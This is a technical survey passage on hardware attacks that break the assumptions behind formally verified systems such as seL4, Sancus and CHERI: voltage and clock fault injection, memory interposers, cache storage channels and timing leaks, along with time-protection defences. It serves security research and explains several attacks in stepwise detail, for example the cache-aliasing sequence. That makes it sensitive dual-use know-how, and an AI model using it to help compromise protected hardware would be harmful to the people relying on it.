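Processors save energy by lowering their voltage and clock speed when there is little work to do, and many let the operating system choose the settings. In *CLKscrew*, Tang and colleagues used these controls to cause faults in a Nexus 6 phone. They found no hardware limit to stop software from choosing a clock speed and voltage at which the processor made errors.

The attack targeted TrustZone, a part of Arm processors that runs trusted code separately from the phone's main operating system. The hardware prevents the operating system from reading TrustZone's memory. But trusted and untrusted code share the same cores, and the operating system can change a core's speed while trusted code runs on it. The attack requires a malicious driver in the phone's kernel but not physical access.

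The researchers first wrote their own AES decryption program, because they had no access to a real one, and loaded it into TrustZone with a secret key. They needed about 20 attempts on average to corrupt a single byte at the right point in the calculation. Using one correct and one faulty result, an ordinary computer took about 12 minutes to narrow the possible keys to 3,650, few enough to try them all.

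In a second attack, Tang and colleagues made TrustZone load a program signed with their own key. The fault had to hit an operation lasting about 65,000 clock cycles in a signature check that took more than 1.1 billion. They blame the design of energy management and say that neither the hardware nor the software had a bug.

Intel's processors had a similar control. *Plundervolt*, by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, used an undocumented register that lowers the processor's voltage in steps of about a millivolt. It targeted SGX, an Intel feature that protects a region of memory, called an enclave, even from the operating system. SGX detects Rowhammer flips because it checks the integrity of data read back from memory. Plundervolt causes errors inside the processor, before the data reaches memory, so the integrity check doesn't detect them.

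Murdock and colleagues ran an enclave program that repeated the same multiplication until the answer changed, which would never happen on a working processor. When they lowered the voltage, the answer changed, and in that set-up the same bit was wrong every time. Additions and shifts never failed in their tests, possibly because multiplication sends signals along longer paths.

They also used the RSA attack on Intel's cryptographic library. At first they kept the voltage low throughout the calculation and got useless results, probably because both halves were wrong. When they restored the voltage a third of the way through, they recovered a full 2,048-bit key from a single faulty result. Inducing a fault in Intel's AES instructions gave them a 128-bit key within a couple of minutes.

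Even code that computes no secrets is vulnerable. To find an entry in an array, a program multiplies the entry's position by the size of each entry. Murdock and colleagues built an example enclave that looked up approved software authors in an array of about 530,000 entries of 33 bytes each. A wrong multiplication sent the lookup outside the enclave, to memory that the attacker controlled. The program's code had no memory errors, and a proof of its memory safety would have been valid.

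Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues (2019), in *V0LTpwn*, attacked SGX in the same way at about the same time. They ran power-hungry instructions alongside the victim to increase the strain on the processor. The attack got past the hardware error detection and correction built into Intel's processors. They note that it relies on no software vulnerability, so the target could even be formally verified, but they did not test it on a verified program.

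Intel responded to both groups with microcode updates. Other researchers later caused the same faults with a circuit board that costs about $30. The board connects directly to the chip that regulates the processor's voltage, so Intel's updates do not stop the attack.

All three software attacks require control of the operating system, so they matter most where the hardware is supposed to protect a program from the operating system. They could also matter for seL4, though this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. seL4 runs device drivers as ordinary user programs and gives each driver access to its device's registers. On the Nexus 6, software controls the clock and voltage by writing to registers as if they were memory. If a system gave a power-management driver access to registers like these, the driver could cause faults in the kernel using only writes that its capabilities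 allow. The integrity theorem limits which memory the driver can write to, but the hardware model doesn't include the effect of writing to a clock register on calculations in the kernel and other programs.

### Tampering between the processor and its memory

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP extend the idea of SGX to whole virtual machines. A customer can rent a computer in a data centre without having to trust the company that runs it. The processor encrypts the data it writes to memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement that the customer's software is running on genuine protected hardware. Since late 2024, researchers have published four attacks on the connection between the processor and its memory.

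In BadRAM, the attacker reprograms a small chip on the memory module that reports the module's size when the computer starts. The chip then reports twice the real capacity, so two different addresses lead to the same location. The processor guards one of the addresses, and the attacker uses the other to copy and replace the encrypted data. AMD released firmware that checks for this at startup.

Battering RAM gets past such checks with an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory module and its socket. The board behaves normally while the computer starts, then redirects addresses.

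WireTap and TEE.fail use an interposer to record the traffic. The processors they target use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An eavesdropper can therefore see when a value repeats, even without being able to decrypt the traffic directly. Both attacks use these repeats to recover the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with one of these keys can produce a valid attestation for a computer that has no protection, and so can use physical access to one machine to deceive the customers of another.

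| Attack | Published | Targets | Assumption it falsified | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | SEV-SNP | Memory modules report their true size | $10 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP | Memory that passes a check at startup behaves the same way afterwards | $50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | SGX | Nobody can exploit repeated values in encrypted memory traffic | Under $1,000 |
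| TEE.fail | 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | The same, for faster DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products aren't meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind, which is consistent with what they had published before. The attacks require someone to install hardware in the machine and, in several cases, to control its operating system. But the company that runs a data centre can do both, and many customers use these products so that they don't have to trust that company.

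seL4's hardware assumption also excludes tampering. Its proofs rely on memory returning the last value that the kernel wrote, and an interposer that redirects addresses would make this false without causing any fault in the processor.

### Random faults on seL4

Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone (2019), in *Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS Multicores*, measured how faults affect a system running on seL4. They were interested in natural faults, such as those cosmic rays cause in satellites. They ran the Redis database on seL4 while a spare processor core flipped random bits in memory. A client on another machine used checksums to check whether the returned data was correct.

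On an x86 computer, about 60,000 flips led to 2,297 observed errors, a rate of about 4 per cent. In about half of these, the client received corrupted data or failed. In the rest, programs on the server crashed. On the Arm-based Sabre Lite board, 243,000 flips led to 1,000 errors. The rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers targeted different parts of memory on the two machines.

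The researchers then tested a protection called redundant co-execution, which runs two or three copies of the whole software system, including the kernel, each on its own core with its own memory. When the copies enter the kernel, they wait for each other and compare an event count and a checksum that summarize what each has done. If only two copies are running and they disagree, the system has to stop. With three, the two that agree can usually vote out the other and carry on, which takes a few milliseconds at most.

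The researchers also caused faults by flipping bits in the saved registers of a program that computed checksums, and by running the Sabre Lite 9 per cent above its maximum clock speed. In the table, an error counts as caught if the system detected it before it did any harm outside the system.

| Fault | Copies | Errors observed | Errors not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flips, x86 | 1 | 2,297 | 2,297 |
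| | 2 | 2,340 | 19 |
| | 3 | 2,340 | 22 |
| Memory flips, Arm | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| | 2 | 1,000 | 4 |
| | 3 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Register flips, x86 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| | 2 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Overclocking, Arm | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| | 2 | 1,000 | 25 |
| | 3 | 1,000 | 24 |

Some of the uncaught errors came from parts of the system that exist only once, such as the memory that the network card reads and writes. Leaving outgoing network data out of the comparison raised the share of uncaught errors on the Arm board to 39 per cent with two copies and 31 per cent with three.

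In the x86 memory test with three copies, the kernel raised three exceptions, which the seL4 proof rules out as long as the hardware works. According to the logs, corrupted kernel instructions caused two of the exceptions. The third may have come from a flip that changed the recorded type of a kernel object, which led the kernel to follow an invalid pointer. The kernel halts when it raises an exception, so the researchers counted all three as caught.

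Overclocking disrupted the system more than flipping bits did. The unprotected board usually crashed before the test had properly begun, and two of its errors were kernel exceptions. Of the 49 errors that escaped with two or three copies, 43 left the system unresponsive and six restarted it. Shen and colleagues explain that their method assumes the hardware mostly works, whereas overclocking can affect several components almost at once. They don't claim that overclocking produces the same faults as radiation. Overclocking is closer to an attacker's clock glitch, although an attacker would time the glitch to hit a particular instruction.

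The protection increases running time by 30 to 100 per cent, according to microkerneldude's *Can seL4 reduce the cost of satellites?* (2019). The article also describes the replicated kernel as a research prototype that should ideally be verified, so users then had to choose between a kernel with a proof and a kernel that could detect faults.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Hardware Faults on Program Execution in a Microkernel Environment*, Bekele and Limbrick (2022) compared seL4 with Linux by using a debugger to flip bits at random moments while benchmark programs ran. They found fewer silent data corruptions, which are errors that change a program's result without any warning, on seL4. The experiment compared the effects of random faults and didn't test whether either kernel would stop an attacker.

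### What a chosen fault can do

Tests with random faults understate the danger from an attacker, who can choose which bit to flip and when. Most of the flips in Shen and colleagues' experiments had no visible effect, probably because they hit data that nothing used again. But in the RSA example, any error in one half of the calculation reveals the key, and a single well-placed flip in a page-table entry can give a program access to another program's memory.

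An attacker might also defeat redundancy by lowering the voltage so that every copy of a system produces the same wrong answer, which a vote between the copies would not reveal. Murdock and colleagues found that all the cores of the Intel processors they tested share one voltage, and in their looped multiplication the same bit was wrong every time. But Kenjar and colleagues found that each core produces different faults at low voltage, which would make the attack harder. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on replicated seL4.

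A study of CHERI, another security architecture, counted how many chosen faults an attacker needs. CHERI processors store limits and permissions with every pointer and check them each time a program uses the pointer. A hidden tag bit marks genuine pointers, so programs can't forge them. This prevents many common attacks that exploit memory errors. CHERI's specification excludes physical attacks, as the seL4 assumptions do.

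Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, simulated two kinds of fault in an emulator. One flips bits in a pointer's stored limits or tag, and the other makes the processor skip the check when a program writes to memory. With only one or two faults per attack, Schreyer carried out four attacks that CHERI is meant to prevent, including buffer overflows and taking control of which code a program runs next.

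An emulator puts every fault exactly where the experimenter wants it, so these figures are the fewest faults an attacker would need. An attack on a real chip would probably take many attempts. CHERI still made attacks harder than on an ordinary processor, where a software bug alone can be enough. To take control of a program's execution by flipping bits, the attacker also had to supply a genuine pointer or use a second fault to restore the tag. Schreyer recommends protecting the stored limits with error-correcting memory or authentication codes, and doing the most important checks twice.

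## Have verified systems actually been broken this way, and outside the laboratory?

In the laboratory, researchers have broken at least three systems that had security proofs, by exploiting hardware behaviour that the proofs left out or described wrongly. Outside the laboratory, people have used hardware attacks against pay-television cards since the 1990s, and later against games consoles, but the software in those products had no such proofs. No public report describes criminals defeating a formally verified system through its hardware.

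### A hypervisor that checked one value and used another

A hypervisor runs several operating systems on one machine and keeps them apart. In *Cache Storage Channels* (2016), Guanciale, Dam and colleagues took control of an ARMv7 hypervisor that their own group had verified. The proof used a hardware model without caches, in which every read returns the value most recently written to memory.

The hypervisor let its guest, a copy of Linux, write its own page tables in guest memory. When Linux asked the hypervisor to use a table, the hypervisor made that memory read-only, checked every entry, and then activated the table. If the entries referred only to memory that Linux was allowed to use, Linux could not escape.

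The attack exploits a setting in each mapping that tells the processor whether it may keep the data in its cache. Ordinary memory is normally cacheable and device registers are not. Arm advises programmers not to map the same memory both ways. If they do, an uncacheable access may find that the cache already holds a copy of the data, and the processor is allowed to ignore that copy and go straight to main memory. An attacker can use this to make the cache and main memory disagree:

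1. The attacker maps one physical location at two virtual addresses, one cacheable and one uncacheable.
2. The attacker writes 0, an acceptable value, through the uncacheable address. It goes to main memory.
3. A read through the cacheable address copies the 0 into the cache.
4. The attacker writes 1, a forbidden value, through the uncacheable address, and then gives up that mapping. Main memory now holds 1 and the cache still holds 0.
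5. The victim checks the value through the cacheable address. It gets 0 from the cache and accepts it.
6. The processor needs the space and removes the line from the cache. No program has written to the cached copy, so the processor discards it without updating main memory.
7. The victim uses the value. It is no longer in the cache, so the processor fetches the 1 from main memory.

For the hypervisor, 0 stands for a harmless page-table entry and 1 for an entry that gives Linux access to memory it should never reach. The researchers' Linux guest took complete control of the BeagleBoard it ran on, a small Arm computer.

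Programmers already know that an attacker may change a value between its check and its use, for instance from another processor core. Usually, making the memory read-only prevents the change. Here the attacker finishes writing before the check starts, so the read-only step comes too late. The error was in the model of ordinary reads and writes; the hypervisor's code did what its designers intended, and no bit in memory flipped.

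Guanciale and colleagues used the same trick to steal a key from an AES service running in TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 2. The attacker again leaves 0 in the cache and 1 in main memory, lets the victim run, and reads the location through the cacheable address. If the victim used memory that belongs in the same cache set, it may have pushed the attacker's line out of the cache. The attacker reads 1 if the line was pushed out and 0 if it wasn't. Because the AES service used key-dependent table lookups, these reads leaked information about the key, and the researchers recovered all 128 bits after 850 encryptions.

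Prime+Probe obtains similar information by timing reads, but this attack needs no clock because the information appears as an ordinary value in the attacker's own memory. Making clocks less precise would therefore not stop it.

That matters for seL4 because its confidentiality theorem covers the contents of memory, though not timing. On Arm, a program that holds the capability for a page can choose whether to map it as cacheable. If the processor ignores unexpected copies in the cache, and the kernel does not clear the cache when it switches partitions, a program might be able to read such a value on seL4 too. The theorem would not apply, because it assumes that cache management has no effect on behaviour. This is an inference, not a demonstrated attack. The attack on the hypervisor's integrity would be harder to reproduce, since seL4 writes page-table entries itself and does not accept tables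 that a guest has filled in.

The researchers measured several defences:

| Defence | Protects | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Flush the caches | Integrity | 8× |
| Evict only the relevant lines | Integrity | 0.2× |
| Make memory accesses independent of secrets | Confidentiality | 5× |
| Keep secret-dependent accesses out of the cache | Confidentiality | 6× |
| Forbid uncacheable aliases of ordinary memory | Both | 0.15× |

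The simplest defence is to restrict which mappings the hypervisor accepts, which software alone can enforce. Processor designers could remove the problem by making uncacheable accesses take account of any copy in the cache.

The group then repaired its proof in *Formal Verification of Integrity-Preserving Countermeasures Against Cache Storage Side-Channels* (Nemati, Baumann, Guanciale and Dam, 2018). They added caches to the hardware model and proved that the defences restore the hypervisor's integrity. The central condition is coherency, which means that the cache and main memory must have no differences that the hypervisor can observe in the memory it depends on. They checked their analysis in the HOL4 proof assistant using a generic hardware model, so anyone who applies the result to a particular chip still has to show that the chip fits that model.

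### Sancus and VRASED

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens tested two security architectures for small embedded processors, both with formal proofs. Sancus provides enclaves, protected regions of memory like those in Intel's SGX. VRASED performs remote attestation, in which a device proves to another computer what software it contains. Both extend the openMSP430, an open design for a simple microcontroller with no speculative execution.

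The researchers found attacks on both systems, and every attack broke a proven security property. In all, they identified more than 16 places where a model was wrong or incomplete, and grouped the causes into mismatches between the implementation and the model, attacker capabilities missing from the model, and deductive errors.

The Sancus proof concerned interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its work and run a handler. The processor finishes its current instruction first, so the delay before the handler starts depends on how long that instruction takes. An attacker who interrupts an enclave at a chosen moment can use the delay to work out which branch the enclave took. A version called Sancus_V pads this delay to a constant length.

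Its designers proved that, with the padding, interrupts give an attacker no extra power. In simplified notation, with A for an attacker who cannot interrupt the enclave and A⁺ for one who can:

A[T(s₀)] ≈ A[T(s₁)] ⇒ A⁺[T(s₀)] ≈ A⁺[T(s₁)]

T(s) is the enclave's program running with secret s, and ≈ means that the attacker cannot tell the two runs apart. The theorem lets programmers ignore interrupts, because code that keeps its secret from A also keeps it from A⁺. It does not prove that any particular enclave is secure.

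Seven of the mismatches that Bognar and colleagues found were in Sancus. The table lists them, along with two that other researchers found later.

| What the processor did | What the model had | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Took an extra cycle for the first instruction after an interrupt | No extra cycle | Model of timing |
| Took 7 cycles for one instruction | At most 6 cycles | Model of timing |
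| Let an interrupted enclave resume more than once | Forbidden | Implementation |
| Let the interrupt handler restart an interrupted enclave | Forbidden | Implementation |
| Allowed several enclaves | One enclave | Model too narrow |
| Let enclaves access unprotected memory | Forbidden | Implementation |
| Let enclaves change how interrupts behave | Forbidden | Implementation |
| Reset itself after a forbidden memory access (found later) | Raised an exception | Implementation |
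| Let an enclave reset the processor (found later) | Forbidden | Implementation |

The last column involves some judgement, because changing either side could fix a mismatch. The seven-cycle instruction was only one cycle longer than the padding allowed for, but an attacker who interrupted it could still detect it.

The mismatch over unprotected memory leaks a secret through the timing of a write. Suppose an enclave writes 42 to unprotected memory and then does nothing for one cycle if its secret is 0, but does nothing for one cycle and then writes 42 if its secret is 1. Both branches take the same time and leave the same value in memory, so an attacker who can only wait for the enclave to finish learns nothing. An attacker who interrupts the enclave during the first instruction finds 42 if the secret is 0 and the old value if it is 1. The model excluded this leak because its enclaves could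 not write to unprotected memory.

Another of the attacks used a channel that the model left out. Devices that use DMA share memory with the processor, and the two cannot always use it in the same cycle. A hostile device can infer when the enclave uses memory by watching when its own requests are delayed. The model had no such device, so implementing the model correctly would not have closed the channel.

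Neither set of attacks needed a physical chip. Bognar and colleagues ran theirs in a cycle-accurate simulation of the processors' Verilog code, the hardware description from which engineers build the circuit. Most of the differences were therefore between the mathematical model and the Verilog. Both are exact descriptions, so comparing them could have revealed these differences before anyone made a chip.

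Three other open-source architectures, RATA, APEX and PURE, build on VRASED and rely on its security arguments. Bognar and colleagues warned that the attacks might affect them too. They reproduced one attack on APEX but did not test all the attacks on all the derivatives. A proof that relies on an earlier one can inherit errors in the earlier proof's model.

### Repairs that exposed further faults

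Two of the three attackers, Van Bulck and Piessens, had helped write the Sancus proof. The team published patches with the attacks but warned that the patches were ad hoc, did not address the causes, and could not guarantee that no other vulnerabilities remained.

In response, *Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) introduced ALVIE, a tool that builds a model by observing the implementation. Busi was also the lead author of the Sancus proof. The user lists the actions that an attacker and an enclave may take. ALVIE runs many combinations of these actions on a simulator generated from the Sancus Verilog code, records what the attacker could observe, and constructs an automaton (a finite set of states with transitions between them) that reproduces the observations. It does this for each secret, with and without interrupts, and checks whether the theorem holds for the resulting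 automata.

ALVIE found six of the seven known mismatches in the original version of Sancus. It missed the one involving several enclaves because it could not yet create more than one enclave. For each of the six, it found the attack in every version before the relevant patch and in none after it.

It also describes two new attacks on the fully patched version. Sancus now blocked enclaves from accessing unprotected memory and reset the processor after a violation. Suppose an enclave attempts a forbidden access immediately if its secret is 0, and one cycle later if it is 1. Without interrupts, the attacker sees a reset in both cases. If the attacker times an interrupt to arrive during the first instruction, the interrupt handler runs before the reset only if the secret is 1, so the attacker learns the secret. The same leak occurs if the enclave resets the processor deliberately.

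ALVIE's clean results are weaker than a proof. It tests its automaton on randomly chosen sequences of actions, and with the settings that Busi and colleagues used, their theorem gives:

confidence ≥ 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, probability of no error ≥ 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96

These figures apply to sequences drawn at random the way ALVIE draws them, but an attacker will look for the rare sequence that the sampling missed. The results also cover only the actions the user listed, which did not include DMA.

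The obvious repair was to make the processor follow the model and raise an exception, which passes control to a handler that the attacker can supply. Busi and colleagues pointed out that code leaking only through interrupts would then also leak to an attacker who couldn't use them, because the exception would reveal when the violation occurred. The theorem would hold again because this weaker attacker had become stronger. They suggested that the processor could instead ignore forbidden accesses and resets, which would stop the leak but require a new proof.

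Then the model itself turned out to be wrong. Busi, Degano and colleagues, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, a paper from September 2024, gave a counterexample to the theorem. An enclave tests its secret and takes one of two branches, both of which end in a forbidden write:

- If the secret is not zero, it runs two instructions that do nothing, taking one cycle each, and then a forbidden write that takes four cycles.
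- If the secret is zero, it runs a different forbidden write that takes six cycles.

Both branches raise an exception six cycles after the test, so an attacker who cannot use interrupts cannot tell them apart. Suppose the attacker schedules an interrupt for just after the test. If the secret is not zero, the interrupt arrives during a one-cycle instruction and the interrupt handler runs. If the secret is zero, the interrupt arrives during the long write, and when that instruction ends, the exception takes priority and the exception handler runs. The attacker learns whether the secret is zero by seeing which handler runs.

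The proof itself was wrong, because its model allows the attack. The designers had proved the theorem without a proof assistant, and nobody had found a flaw in its logic in the four years since its publication. Earlier attacks had all exploited the implementation or the assumptions. The researchers also confirmed the leak in the public Verilog code.

Their repair starts the exception handler a fixed time after the offending instruction begins. If that time is six cycles, the handler starts eight cycles after the test when the secret is nonzero and six cycles after it when the secret is zero. An attacker without interrupts can now see this difference, so interrupts reveal nothing more and the counterexample disappears. The enclave still leaks, and its programmer is responsible for avoiding such code. In their slides for *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, the researchers noted that their argument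 for the repair was not yet a proof, and that a proof would require reworking part of the original one.

### Verified systems that held up

Evidence on the other side includes tests in which skilled attackers failed. From 2012, the US defence research agency DARPA ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to build vehicles that resist hacking. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to isolate parts of the helicopter's mission computer and generated other software from languages that rule out common errors.

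DARPA hired a red team, a group of professional attackers, to test the results. Before the rebuild, the team took over the vehicles with little trouble. According to Kevin Hartnett's article *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2016), the attackers had six weeks with the Little Bird in the summer of 2015. They started with access to the helicopter's camera software but could not reach anything that controlled the flight. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who worked on the programme at DARPA, discuss its methods and their limits in *The HACMS program*.

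This is good evidence about software attacks. The red team knew the system well and started with access to one component, as if it had already broken in. Its attack might well have succeeded against a kernel with an ordinary memory error. But the exercise had no comparison group, such as the same design on an unverified microkernel, so we cannot tell how much of the result came from the proof and how much from dividing the system into isolated parts.

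The red team's failure is much weaker evidence about the attacks in this report. The published accounts describe attacks through software, and none describes hammering memory or disturbing the processor's voltage. Nobody outside a few laboratories and companies knew about Spectre until more than two years after the red team's attempt. The failure therefore supports the theorem under its assumptions but leaves the assumptions about hardware largely untested.

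*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) covers ordinary bugs rather than hardware attacks. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree even when machines fail and messages go missing. The study reports 16 bugs, found by reviewing and testing three verified implementations, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some crashed servers, and others gave clients wrong results or lost data.

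"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols, which are the hardest part of such a system to get right. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. In Chapar, for example, a duplicated network packet could break the consistency that the proof guaranteed. The proof assumed that the network delivers each message once, but the shim used a protocol that can deliver a message twice.

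These bugs came from models of the network and the operating system that differed from the real ones, as the hypervisor's model of memory did, and not from attackers or faulty hardware. The study also found that most of the faulty assumptions concerned a small part of the unverified code, mainly where it met the verified code. PK, a testing tool written for the study, concentrates on those boundaries and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Ordinary testing was thus an effective, low-effort complement to the proofs, at least for errors that show up without an attacker.

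### Hardware attacks on products in use

People outside research have used hardware attacks for profit and for access to their own devices for about three decades. Pay-television companies gave each subscriber a smart card with the keys for decoding channels, so the people with the most reason to attack the card had it at home. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) described glitches in a card's clock signal as the simplest and most practical glitch attack at the time.

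One of the clearest cases involved the American broadcaster DirecTV, which sent signals that damaged pirated cards so that they entered an endless loop whenever they started. The loop was correct code that no input could end. Pirates responded with "unloopers", devices that glitched the card at the right moment, causing a fault that made its processor skip out of the loop.

Games consoles have a similar problem, because their owners want to run software that the manufacturer has not approved. Microsoft's Xbox 360 had a small hypervisor that ran only signed code. Hackers found a software flaw in an early version, and Microsoft fixed it. In 2007 they got around the fix with a timing attack on the console's startup code. The code compared a 16-byte authentication value one byte at a time and stopped at the first difference, so a correct byte made the comparison take slightly longer. They could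 find each byte separately:

16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts at most, instead of up to 2¹²⁸

This let owners load an older version of the system that still had the flaw, until Microsoft closed that route too. In 2011, the hackers GliGli and Tiros published the reset glitch hack. A small added chip slowed the processor down and sent its reset line a pulse too short to restart it properly. If the pulse arrived while the processor was comparing a hash (a short fingerprint of the code), the processor acted as though the two values matched and ran a modified loader. The chip restarted the console and tried again until the attack worked. Sellers offered the chips to the public.

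The attack on Sony's PlayStation 3 resembles the Rowhammer attack on page tables. According to Nate Lawson's analysis *How the PS3 hypervisor was hacked* (2010), George Hotz ran Linux on the console, which Sony then allowed, and had the hypervisor map the same block of memory many times and then release it. As the hypervisor erased the page-table entries for the block, Hotz sent a pulse of about 40 nanoseconds to the memory bus, so that some of the erasures never reached memory. Linux kept access to a block that the hypervisor had recorded as free. He then got the hypervisor to put a new page table in that block, and edited it. Sony withdrew the option to install Linux in April 2010, citing security.

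Some of these attacks were sold as products, and Team Xecuter's is among the best-documented criminal uses of fault injection. The group, which sold devices for running pirated games, released chips in 2020 that disturbed the voltage of the Nintendo Switch's processor as it started. In 2022, a US court sentenced a member of the group, Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison.

Fault injection has worked on hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency. In 2020, Kraken Security Labs used a voltage glitch to extract the encrypted key material from Trezor wallets, which took about 15 minutes of physical access. In 2022, the engineer Joe Grand used fault injection on a Trezor to recover about $2 million in cryptocurrency for an owner who had forgotten the PIN. Public accounts describe researchers and owners using the technique, but confirmed thefts are hard to find.

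Evidence of hostile power analysis is also thinner than evidence of hostile glitching, though researchers have shown that power analysis works on consumer products. In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (2008), Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues used it against KeeLoq, a cipher in remote controls for cars and garage doors. After extracting a manufacturer's master key from a receiver, they could copy a remote control by intercepting two of its messages. A criminal could do the same and leave little evidence, but public cases are lacking.

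None of these products ran formally verified software, so they are not evidence of how well proofs hold up outside the laboratory. They do show that attackers turn to hardware when they have the device, can try as often as necessary, and face software that has become difficult to break. On the Xbox 360, hackers moved to timing attacks and then to glitch attacks after Microsoft fixed the software flaw. A proof makes software even harder to break, so attackers who have a verified device would probably turn to the hardware sooner.

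### Rowhammer and Spectre outside the laboratory

There is no publicly confirmed case of criminals or spies using Rowhammer or Spectre against a victim, although working Spectre exploits exist. In 2021, the security researcher Julien Voisin found some on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. One could read the file of password hashes on a vulnerable Linux machine. The exploits appeared to come from CANVAS, a commercial toolkit for security testers, and their presence on VirusTotal does not show that anyone used them on a victim.

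Attackers have good reasons to prefer other methods. Most of these attacks require running code on the victim's machine, and someone who can do that can often get its data more easily through an unpatched bug or a stolen password. Spectre exploits also depend on the exact processor and software version, and Rowhammer depends on which cells in a particular memory module are weak. Even an exploit that fits its target may be slow and unreliable, as TONTOU was.

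The absence of reported Spectre attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for most kinds of attack. The researchers who disclosed Meltdown and Spectre wrote on their website that they did not know whether anyone had exploited them, and that exploitation leaves no traces in ordinary log files. If an attacker uses Spectre to steal a password, investigators later see only a normal login. Monitoring software might detect unusual numbers of cache misses, but few organisations keep those records long enough to check them afterwards.

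Rowhammer is easier to notice because it often flips the wrong bits and crashes programs, and error-correcting memory can log the errors it corrects. But an administrator who sees a crash or a burst of memory errors will probably blame a faulty module and replace it, which also removes the evidence. Cloud providers are in the best position to detect hammering across many machines, but they rarely publish what they find.

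Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions in the field without an attacker. Google engineers Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines computed wrong results, often only for certain instructions and without warning. One core made the same error when encrypting data with AES as when decrypting it, so data it had encrypted decrypted correctly on that core but came out as gibberish on any other. A program that checked its encryption by decrypting on the same core would have found nothing wrong.

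## Can the model be extended to cover the leaks?

Verifiers can add timing, speculation and faults to a hardware model, and the resulting proofs rule out attacks that earlier proofs did not cover. Each addition also brings a new assumption about the hardware. In July 2026, researchers were still proving that the abstract specification of the seL4 kernel prevents timing leaks between programs, and they had not yet extended the result to the C code.

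### Partition, flush and pad

Programs can affect each other's timing because they share parts of the processor, and time protection removes the sharing. The kernel divides the parts that it can between domains, which are programs or groups of programs that it has to isolate from each other. It flushes the other parts whenever it switches domains, and makes every switch take the same time. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) described an experimental version of seL4 that does this and measured how well it worked.

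The kernel divides the larger caches by colouring. The number of colours available is:

colours = S / (w × P)

A cache has S/(wP) colours, where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of lines in each set, and P is the size of a page. The second-level cache of an Intel Haswell processor holds 256 KiB with 8 lines per set, so with 4 KiB pages it has 8 colours. The first-level data cache holds 32 KiB, also with 8 lines per set, so it has only one colour. The kernel cannot partition it by colour and has to flush it instead. The kernel also has to flush the TLB and the branch predictor, because the processor looks them up by virtual address and the kernel doesn't control which virtual addresses programs use.

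Domains also share the kernel. Each system call loads kernel code into the cache, and Ge and colleagues used this on Haswell to send 395 bits per second between two programs that shared no cache colours. They closed the channel by giving each domain its own copy of the kernel, stored in memory of that domain's colours.

When a domain's time runs out, the modified kernel goes through these steps:

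1. It blocks the interrupts that belong to the outgoing domain.
2. It switches to the incoming domain and that domain's copy of the kernel.
3. It flushes the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictor.
4. It reads the small amount of data that all the kernel copies share, so that this data should be in the cache whoever ran before.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
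6. It returns to the incoming domain's program.

The wait in step 5 hides how long the flush took. A flush has to write modified data back to memory, so it takes longer if the outgoing domain modified more. Without the wait, a sender on the Sabre Lite board used this difference in flush time to convey 1.4 bits per switch. The researchers set the wait to 62.5 microseconds on that board and 58.8 microseconds on Haswell.

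### How much still leaked

Ge and colleagues estimated each channel's mutual information, the average number of bits the receiver learns from each thing the sender does. Random noise makes this estimate slightly positive even if nothing leaks. To find how large an estimate noise alone could produce, they shuffled the receiver's measurements 100 times, which destroys any real connection with the sender, and recalculated the estimate each time. The table gives some of the results in thousandths of a bit.

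| Processor | Channel | No protection | Time protection | Highest estimate that noise would explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell | First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| | TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| | Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Sabre Lite | First-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| | First-level instruction cache | 2,500 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
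| | Branch target buffer | 7.5 | 62.2 | 73.5 |
| | Second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Time protection removed nearly all of the leakage. The clear exception was a leak through Haswell's second-level cache, which colouring should have closed. Ge and colleagues attribute it to the prefetcher, because the leak fell to 6.4 thousandths of a bit when they turned the prefetcher off.

The Sabre Lite results are weaker evidence than they look. For the branch target buffer, the noise in the protected test was larger than the original leak, so the test couldn't have detected that leak even if the protection had no effect. Heiser's measurements from earlier in 2018 also showed that the instruction-cache channel remained partly open on the same processor core after flushing.

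The overhead was low. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds, compared with less than 2 for an ordinary one and 271 or more for flushing every cache. With time slices of 10 milliseconds, the wait slowed programs by at most 0.7 per cent. Giving a program only half of the cache slowed most benchmarks by less than 2 per cent. Passing messages between programs became 13 to 15 per cent slower on the Sabre Lite and no slower on Haswell.

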